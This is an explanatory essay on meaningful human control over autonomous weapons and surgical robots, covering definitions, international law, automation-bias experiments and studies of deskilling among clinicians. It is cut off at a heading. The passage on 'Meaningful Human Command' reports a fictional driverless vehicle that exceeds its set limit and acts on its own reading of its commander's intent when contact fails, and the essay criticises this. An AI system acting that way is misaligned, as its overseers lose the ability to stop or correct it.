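# Human control over lethal and high-stakes autonomous decisions: a fixed limit or one that depends on context

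## The decisions at issue and three ways a limit can be fixed

Some machines can attack a target or operate on a patient without a person approving each step. People in law, ethics and engineering debate which steps a human must still make or authorise. Armed forces have used such machines for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and robots that can sew tissue by themselves raise a similar question in surgery. Some people want a fixed rule that applies the same way in all circumstances, while others want the degree of human control to depend on the speed of events, the surroundings, the risk and the reliability of the machine.

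The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. As the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are a lawful kind of target, compile a library of the signals those radars emit, set how certain a match must be and mark out the area. The munition then flies there, compares each signal it detects with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the munition automatically aborts the attack. No person approves the particular radar as a target, and the operators may never have known that it existed.

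*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) tests a version of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews together two cut ends of intestine through small incisions. An operator starts the planning. The robot waits for a pause in breathing, maps the tissue and draws up two stitching plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one that adds extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards any plan that it predicts will make the tool collide with the tissue, and the operator chooses from what remains. The robot then sews, taking new images after each stitch. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan. On synthetic bowel, it placed 83% of 118 stitches correctly on the first try, and the operator adjusted the tool's position for the others.

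With both machines, a person sets the task and the machine carries out the individual acts. The STAR operator sees a plan for the particular bowel before the needle moves and watches the robot follow it, while the Harpy's operator approves only a description of the target.

### The steps of an attack

Armed forces treat an attack as a series of decisions. NATO's procedure for targets that appear without warning is to find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Planned strikes follow a longer procedure that includes intelligence checks, a formal legal validation and a commander's approval. Six plain steps cover the parts of these procedures that matter for human control.

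| Step | What has to happen | What machines already do | Who does it in a Harpy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect objects in the area | Project Maven, a US programme, picks out objects in video and satellite images | The munition |
| Identify | Establish what kind of thing an object is | Software matches signals or images with a stored profile | The munition, using a library that people compiled |
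| Select | Choose this object rather than another | Some tools reportedly rank targets by priority | The munition, within a category that people chose |
| Approve | Confirm that an attack on it is lawful and authorised | Tools cross-check the intelligence behind a proposed target | People, for the category only |
| Engage | Apply force | Guns and missiles fire or home in by themselves | The munition |
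| Assess | Check the result | Phalanx checks whether it has hit | People or other sensors, since the munition destroys itself |

Machines can perform each of these steps in some setting. Phalanx searches for targets, evaluates threats, fires and assesses kills with no operator input during the cycle. Yet Sari finds no system that automates all of target selection as a headquarters practises it, because some of the work, such as judging whether intelligence is credible, is hard to reduce to formal rules. Commentators often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as an exception because a UN panel credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability in Libya in 2020. Sari replies that even the panel's account does not establish that the weapon itself vetted and legally validated its targets.

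Phalanx can do without that vetting because people did it long ago for a whole class of objects. Any missile flying at a warship is a military target. The approval step in a Harpy attack similarly takes place before launch and covers a category of targets. A match with the library then counts as approval of the individual radar.

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes at least one decision between its output and any strike. Maven and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, both send their output to analysts. Such tools can still reduce the human role to confirming a suggestion.

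### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe a person's role while the machine runs. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without their approval. They are on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if it acts without their approval or supervision. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), compares being in the loop to firing a pistol, which does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, and being on the loop to driving with cruise control.

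Surgical robotics has a version of the second arrangement. *STITCH 2.0* (Hari et al., 2025) describes "augmented dexterity", in which a robot performs a subtask such as suturing while a surgeon watches closely, ready to take over at once. The person may also steer the robot by voice. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins robot responded to spoken commands from the team while performing a long phase of a gallbladder removal on a lifelike model (The Robot Report, *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal*, 2025).

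Sources apply these labels differently. *Warfare* classes a sentry gun as out of the loop, even though the commander who switches it on can also switch it off, because the gun selects targets and fires by itself and a human can hardly keep pace with it. The US Department of Defense, however, has a category of human-supervised autonomous weapons, built so that an operator can halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) gives Phalanx as an example. The American usage is more helpful because it recognises that a weapon can be autonomous, in that it picks and attacks individual targets itself, and still have a person on the loop who could stop it in time.

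In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a drone spotted several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), people set the mission's limits and pressed start, and a pilot stayed connected on standby but never stepped in. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also depended on a map that humans had drawn. Scaleout, the developer, says its system runs entirely on board, without outside infrastructure. Cutting the radio link would remove the pilot from the loop without any change to the software.

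Under the usual definitions, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person launched it and chose its type of target. The US Department of Defense means a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and the draft before the Geneva talks in June 2026 has similar wording. The difficult word is "select". Sari distinguishes choosing a category of target, such as air-defence radars, which people do, from finding a particular radar, which the weapon does. A missile that a pilot fires at a radar already chosen for attack is therefore not autonomous in this sense, even if it homes in by itself. On the usual view, a landmine is not autonomous either, because it reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it with anything.

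### Three duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds those who plan or decide on an attack, whatever weapon they use. Three of its duties come up often in this debate.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. An attacker may target an army's air-defence radar but not the radar of a purely civilian airport. Proportionality forbids an attack even on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, so an attacker may have to leave alone a radar truck parked beside a full school. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. If analysts marked a building as a barracks a week ago, somebody should check that soldiers still use it.

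The duties also come in an order, which causes problems for autonomous weapons. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military gain before the target is identified. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of this body of law, suggests that operators must finish verifying the target before they launch. Sari argues that they cannot do this with a searching weapon, because the duty applies to the actual object the weapon will strike, and no one knows which object that will be when a Harpy takes off. On his analysis, people complete the legal classification in advance, while the machine takes over, wholly or in part, gathering information, testing its reliability and selecting the individual target.

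How much this matters depends on the weapon. A Harpy homes in on a hostile radar's signal, and that signal is what puts the radar in the target category. A weapon that recognises vehicles through a camera uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so it may go wrong when a vehicle's appearance doesn't match its military status. Long patrols are a problem even for the simpler Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a newer model can patrol for hours, and civilians may enter the area after the operator has judged it clear.

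### Principle, threshold and form

Most people now call the missing element "meaningful human control", which roughly means that the person has the knowledge, time and power to make the outcome depend on their judgement. The term came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that from 2013 called for such control over individual attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing written in partnership with Article 36, Roff and Moyes (2016) traced the demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. Roff and Moyes offered working elements of control, such as predictable technology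 and a chance to intervene in time, but left the exact boundary to political negotiation.

That openness helped the phrase spread. By 2020 Amoroso and Tamburrini had reported that the idea was gaining ground across the spectrum of opinion on weapons, and they extended it to other legally and ethically sensitive uses of robots. In surgery, it was combined with an existing practice of grading robots by their level of autonomy, which writers on weapons had also adopted. But the openness also means that people can endorse the phrase while agreeing on very little. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complains that for some people "meaningful" implies a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer who coded part of the targeting software has already exercised some of the control.

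Specifying what is supposed to stay fixed clears up some of the confusion. It could be the principle that a human must be in control, the threshold for which acts need a human's approval, or the form of control, meaning when and how the person exercises it.

Suppose a NATO commander insists that a human must control every attack. For a planned strike on an ammunition depot, a board validates the target, the joint force commander approves it, perhaps weeks ahead, and the crew confirms just before release that this is the right building. For a rocket launcher that appears without warning, one officer with the authority to engage makes the legal and operational judgement in a single decision while sensors track the launcher. The principle and the threshold are the same in both cases, since a person approves the specific target each time, but the form of control differs.

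The STAR team did move the threshold between its two experiments, although a human was in control in both. On synthetic tissue, the robot could drive the needle once the operator had approved the plan. When the researchers went on to four live pigs, they also required the operator to approve the firing of the needle, gave the operator more to monitor and lowered the robot's speed limits. The robot placed only 66% of 86 stitches correctly at the first try in this harder setting, which supported the researchers' caution.

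These distinctions also help clarify the dispute over weapons. US delegates in Geneva have denied that there is "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. That claim concerns threshold and form, so someone who makes it can still hold the principle without exception. The ICRC wants states to fix a threshold by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, which would leave the choice of any human target to a human, and by allowing other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives missiles, radars and warships as the main examples, and reports that existing autonomous weapons already strike these, generally where civilians are absent. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC gave the danger to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters as one reason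 for the prohibition.

A threshold of this kind allows human control to take different forms. A soldier with a rifle and a drone pilot a thousand kilometres away both choose their human targets, though by very different means. So the ICRC's position isn't refuted by the fact that control must look different on a ship under missile attack and in a crowded city. But the ICRC cannot derive its prohibition solely from the principle that humans must stay in control, because a government that accepts this principle may still think a commander has enough control over a weapon by choosing the class of targets it attacks.

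## What makes human control meaningful

Whether a commander who chooses only the class of targets really has control depends on what makes control meaningful, and lawyers, defence analysts and philosophers have defined it in different ways. Four examples bring out the differences:

- A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon.
- An anti-vehicle mine lies under a road and explodes when something heavy enough drives over it.
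- The Phalanx gun on a warship shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches.
- A commander sends out a weapon that searches for armoured vehicles, confines it to one square of the map and sets it to switch itself off after an hour.

### A judgement for each attack

Roff and Moyes list four elements of control to make their two premises usable. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out what it is doing and why. The user must have accurate information about the outcome they want, the machine and the place where it will operate. A person must start the machine while that information still holds, and timely intervention must be possible. Finally, a person must be accountable for the result. The intervention may come from another machine, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it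 could do.

Roff and Moyes infer from the duty of precaution that a person must exercise judgement over each attack, at the tactical level. A general who approves a whole campaign does not satisfy this requirement, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. Otherwise armed forces could greatly reduce the human judgement the law requires, without any change to its text, by stretching the word "attack" to cover a week of strikes across a province with a single human judgement at the start.

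Nobody has settled how large a single attack can be. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack may include several uses of force against several objects, but they leave open how far apart these can be in space and time.

### What people already do with weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examined what advocates of the idea had written and how people use weapons today. They arrived at three components:

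1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Proper design, testing and training give operators effective control over the weapon.

The person with the button lacks meaningful control because they know nothing about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range has it, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide and learns about the target entirely from sensors and computers. The pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Defensive systems like Phalanx, which at least 30 countries owned according to Horowitz and Scharre, are also under meaningful control, because people set the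 rules of engagement, decide when to switch the systems on and turn them off if circumstances change.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics with no connection to the Red Cross, had already proposed a stricter list. It said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be recalled. Most weapons in history would fail ICRAC's standard, so it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous ones.

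That is a good objection to ICRAC's wording, but it assumes that a workable definition must not rule out weapons that armed forces now use without controversy. Anyone who thinks existing weapons already leave people with too little control has no reason to accept this. Roff and Moyes treat it as a matter for negotiation how far current practice should shape the standard, given that control over existing weapons already has limits.

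### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) focuses more on how the machine behaves. It adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this kind of control over the car, while a driver having a seizure does not.

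They derive two conditions from this theory. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can and cannot do, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour.

Tracking concerns how a machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, whether or not anyone is steering. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so control increases as the system responds better to its controllers' intentions and goals. A car that slows down near a school because its designers want children to be safe is tracking a reason, even though nobody has touched the brake. But people's reasons may conflict. *Many roads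 lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, points out that somebody must first establish whose moral reasons count and which norms the system should follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail at tracking. They argued that these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Their argument was partly a judgement about the machines of 2018. If tracking is a matter of degree, better software could improve it.

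### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to the four examples. Horowitz and Scharre discuss the button and the defensive guns, and the other entries follow from the wording of each definition.

| Example | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button and light | No control, because the person acts without awareness | No control, because the person has no information about the target | Depends on what switches the light on, and on whether anyone understands the whole arrangement |
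| Landmine | Control fades as the layer's information goes out of date | Control, if the layer knew enough to judge that the use was lawful | Tracing may succeed, but tracking fails because the mine treats a tank and a bus alike |
| Phalanx | Control, if a missile raid counts as one attack and something can stop the gun in time | Control, through rules, activation and supervision | Tracking is easiest at sea, where few facts matter besides the incoming missile |
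| Area and time limit | Control over one attack, but not over a series of them | Control, if the commander knows enough about the weapon and the area | Tracing succeeds if the commander understands the weapon, but tracking fails if the weapon misses changes that matter |

The definitions differ most on the mine. A soldier who lays it on a road, after carefully checking that only enemy tanks use that road, meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions at that moment. Five years later, buses may be using the road, and the soldier's information would be useless. The difference is over how long a person can control the effects of a past decision.

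The three definitions differ less about the button than the table suggests. If an officer checks each target and only then switches on the light, Horowitz and Scharre can say that the officer is in control, because they allow one person to choose the target and another to release the weapon. Tracking and tracing can lead to the same conclusion. Under all three definitions, a human pressing the button does very little to establish meaningful control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the practical reasons: an operator in the chain may have little information, little time and a bias towards accepting what the machine presents.

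Whether the searching weapon makes one attack or two can depend on where the targets are. Two tanks in one column probably belong to a single attack, but two at opposite corners of the map square, forty minutes apart, may belong to separate attacks. If they do, Roff and Moyes would require a new order. For Horowitz and Scharre, it would be enough that the commander knew the whole square well when the weapon took off. The tracking condition would also require the weapon to hold its fire if a tank crew surrendered.

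Some of this disagreement arises because people use the phrase "meaningful human control" for different purposes. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. The first sees meaningful human control as a way of designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The second sees it as an additional requirement, and holds that a weapon lacking it should be illegal even if people could use it while following every other rule. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes another purpose, avoiding responsibility gaps, where a machine causes harm and no one is morally responsible. A better targeting computer might satisfy the first school, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for the machine's mistakes.

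### From conditions to design

Engineers need something more specific than reasons and responsibility. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Calvert (2025) reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and derives nine principles, including tracking and tracing. Another distinguishes *proximal* controllers, such as drivers and operators, who act close to the machine while it runs, from *distal* ones, such as designers and regulators, who shape it from further away.

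The remaining principles concern how to build and maintain the system. Designers should consider all its parts together, involve a broad range of stakeholders and make clear how the human and the machine share the work. They should evaluate machines both during design and in use, and correct them through deliberate updates and through what users and machines learn from experience. Calvert adds redundancy, a back-up for when something fails, which the theory had not previously included.

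On a ship with a Phalanx gun, the crew member at the console would be a proximal controller. The programmers who define what counts as a threat and the officers who write the rules for switching the gun on would be distal controllers. An engineer using Calvert's method would list these people, check what each knows and can do, and trace the chain from each person to the gun. If the gun later fired at a friendly helicopter, the navy could change the software, and the crew might learn when to switch the gun off.

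Engineers can measure part of meaningful human control. In automated driving, Calvert and others have developed a model that scores tracing by estimating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Tracking is harder to measure because the reasons come from many people, and engineers must define and validate them for each system. Measurement methods also tend to be specific to one field, so a score for cars does not apply to missiles. This is a problem for the debate over weapons because tracking is the condition that autonomous weapons were supposed to fail. An inspector might confirm that a trained officer understands a weapon and accepts responsibility for it, but have no agreed way to measure how well the weapon responds to the reasons that matter.

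### Too vague, too strict or too loose

Even people who find the idea of meaningful human control useful complain that the phrase is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, it risks being only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* reports that lawyers still contest the concept.

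Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" marks work that policymakers have yet to do. They add that telling armed forces to obey existing law has the same fault, because terms like "attack" are open to reinterpretation. Calvert considers the concept's breadth a strength, since it allows a comprehensive approach across different fields. These are fair defenses of a phrase that diplomats negotiate over, but they don't help an officer who needs to know today whether a two-hour patrol is permissible.

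In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) argues that some versions of meaningful human control amount to an undeclared ban on autonomous weapons. If a person must directly control every attack, no weapon may select and attack targets unsupervised. Human Rights Watch openly accepts this conclusion, saying that only a ban can guarantee such control. Wood points out that the requirement would also outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps any weapon that scatters several warheads, since each warhead could count as a separate attack. The point about warheads is unfair to Roff and Moyes, who allow several uses of force within one attack, but their view would still exclude many long-range patrols.

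Wood also rejects tracking as a condition of control, using the example of an office thermostat that he sets to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot detect it. A smarter thermostat that adjusts to his own comfort might even cool the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says he still controls the thermostat but has failed in his duty to his colleague. He would say the same even if he could change the setting only once each morning. He adds that international law does not require a weapon to respond to reasons, because the law addresses people.

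Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that a thermostat that serves one man's comfort and ignores another man's health illustrates their worry. Wood describes control over a device, whereas tracking also concerns whether the device's effects fit people's reasons. The difference hardly matters in an office where someone can walk over and turn the dial, but it matters a great deal once a weapon can no longer be recalled.

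Wood relies on what people do before launch rather than on supervision. They can choose hardware with hard limits, such as a five-mile range that prevents a weapon from attacking a city fifty miles away. They can choose when and where to use the weapon. An anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations may mistake farm machinery for tanks, so a commander can keep it away from farmland or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also set the targeting rules, for instance by requiring matching readings from several sensors.

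On Wood's account, the commander with the map square is therefore in control, provided they know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets, because people may simply defer to it. So a person who approves every strike may have less control than one who launches a weapon and approves no strikes after that.

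This account may permit too much. Wood says that if he fires blindly into the air, he lacks meaningful control over where the bullets land but "very clearly" has it over the weapon, which he is using criminally. Otherwise, he argues, wind would take away a soldier's control too. The comparison is weak, because a trained soldier can estimate what wind will do to a bullet, while a person firing blindly has no idea who may be underneath. Wood's claim about blind fire also conflicts with his demand that users be able to foresee outcomes. If blind fire counts as meaningful control, the requirement excludes almost nothing, and other rules, such as distinction, must set the limits. Wood accepts that those rules may still forbid some weapons and uses, and he doubts that anyone should deploy weapons that go on learning in the field.

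He also insists that machines never decide anything and only execute processes. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has also questioned the idea that machines make decisions. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that machines transform the role of human decision-makers even if they don't make decisions as humans do. That seems right in the case of the map square, where the commander makes a decision about whatever armoured vehicles turn up there, but not about the particular vehicle that the weapon destroys.

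### Command and embedded judgement

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" is the wrong word for what armed forces do. Many Western militaries practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to capable machines, which would act by themselves within the commander's intent while humans remained accountable. They argue that continuous supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can disrupt, and gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy.

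The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional story. A wounded soldier needs urgent surgery, but aircraft cannot reach the unit, so the commander sends the soldier in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks one that is partly under cover and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves when the message arrives.

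Hepworth and colleagues think the vehicle does what a good human subordinate would do. But the story also shows the danger in their proposal. The machine exceeds its limit just when nobody can stop it, relying on its own interpretation of what the commander wants most. The same reasoning could lead an armed vehicle to leave its map square. Hepworth and colleagues admit other gaps. Mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply because a machine cannot trust its commander. Researchers also measure shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand.

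The criticism of "control" is also strongest against a narrow definition of it. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. That resembles ICRAC's list, but Horowitz and Scharre accept missiles that nobody can call back. A commander already meets Horowitz and Scharre's three components if he or she knows a well-tested machine, is properly trained and has enough information to judge that the mission is lawful.

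Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* uses "control" to cover human judgement across the weapon's whole life. Developers exercise judgement when they choose the training data, the learning technique and the operator's display. Unrepresentative data may cause the weapon to misidentify targets even when the operator is careful. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon and limit where it operates, what it targets and how long it runs. Operators guide it, observe it and stop engagements that go wrong. The essay suggests that operators, whom public debate tends to treat as the main safeguard, in some ways have the least control, because they get tired or overloaded and may not keep up with the machine.

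This describes the practice well and fits both tracing and Calvert's distal controllers, but it is inadequate as a substitute for judgement about an attack. An engineer who selects training images makes no judgement about a particular lorry on a particular road two years later. Roff and Moyes rule out such a substitution, since they do not let even a senior commander's decision replace control at the tactical level. The essay's demand that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where is compatible with their view. It would also make vague assurances about human control easier to check.

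### Context within the definitions

The Geneva drafts of 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older term too political. The new wording is less of a change than it seems, because most of the definitions already take context into account. Horowitz and Scharre include it in their second component and insist that a definition fit soldiers storming a building as well as pilots and ships' crews. Roff and Moyes let the meaning of "timely" vary, and note that a commander is less able to predict outcomes as the area grows, the mission lengthens or the surroundings become more complex. The tracking condition concerns reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Wood's limits depend on what else is likely to be in the area. ICRAC's list is the exception, since it requires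 full awareness and a means of aborting the attack in every context.

The definitions hold different things constant. Roff and Moyes require human judgement about every attack, whatever the surroundings. Horowitz and Scharre require enough information to judge lawfulness, and the amount can change from one situation to another. Amoroso and Tamburrini later proposed writing such variations as if-then rules. A commander may know enough to let a weapon search for an hour over a desert where only military vehicles travel, while even ten minutes may be too long over a town. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the same order could therefore amount to meaningful control in the desert but not in the town. Under Roff and Moyes's definition, the weapon would need a new human order before each new attack in both places.

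## When a person approves a machine's choice without judging it

Roff and Moyes would require a new human order before each attack. This secures human judgement only if the person who gives the order judges the attack. Suppose an officer's screen shows a house, a name and a recommendation to strike. The officer may read the intelligence behind the recommendation and agree with it, or may press "approve" because the software has been right all week. Either response satisfies a rule that requires only approval. But approval out of habit is nominal, because the strike would have gone ahead in the same way without the officer.

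### Why approval can become nominal

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. But even an officer without this tendency may be unable to judge because there is too little time, as often happens in air defence, or because there are too many cases. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate fifty a day. At half an hour per target, one officer would need twenty-five hours to review a single day's output.

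More time doesn't help a person who has nothing to check the recommendation against. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice to make. A commander who sees five possible targets can overrule the software's top recommendation. If the software has already removed four of them, or left out a report that casts doubt on the fifth, the commander sees nothing wrong on the screen.

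Career incentives can also encourage deference. As the Modern War Institute points out, a commander who trusts their own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say they used the most advanced tool available. People who leave a task to a machine for long enough may also lose the skill needed to spot its mistakes.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants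 received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds increased switching, while doing well during practice reduced it. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But their figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

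For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' mistakes with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier test who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

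Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people dismiss good advice from algorithms far more often than they follow bad advice. That conclusion looks shaky because the comparison seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer in those trials would count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, and an AI advised them in 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, or nearly all of them.

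*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that come closer to real targeting. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military system that recommends targets and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. Giving participants more detail eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

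The result counts against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it doesn't show that they judge well. Comparing approval rates for two sources cannot establish that either rate is right, and the participants may have trusted the human analysts too much. According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Another reader wondered whether people behave more carefully when they know researchers are studying them.

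Research on senior officers has so far dealt more with attitudes than with behavior. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Officers' stated trust is weak evidence of whether they would catch a wrong target.

Because these experiments assign advice at random, they can show what changes people's minds. But the aeroplane test did not study people who were tired after approving hundreds of targets. Its advice was also wrong about half the time, which is unrealistic for a tool that an army would keep using. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A targeting tool that is right nine times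 in ten may therefore get less scrutiny than the experiments suggest.

### Whether skill survives

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because doctors perform the same examination with and without AI, and researchers can count what the doctors find. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor inspects the bowel. A key measure of a doctor's performance is how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

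Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

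The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. The reasons for examination differed somewhat between the two groups, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer risk, and the average number found per examination barely changed.

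A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
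| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while the software was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only a handful of examinations in the final phase, which makes their result less certain. It could also matter that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found better results among doctors who had learned with AI, although they studied only six people.

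Deskilling is therefore possible but unproven. If the Polish result is right, it is a problem for any policy that relies on experienced supervisors, because those doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience and their detection rate fell within a few months. Colonoscopists also still perform the whole examination when the software is on, whereas an officer who only approves recommendations gets less practice at finding and identifying targets.

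### Patriot, Gaza and Minab

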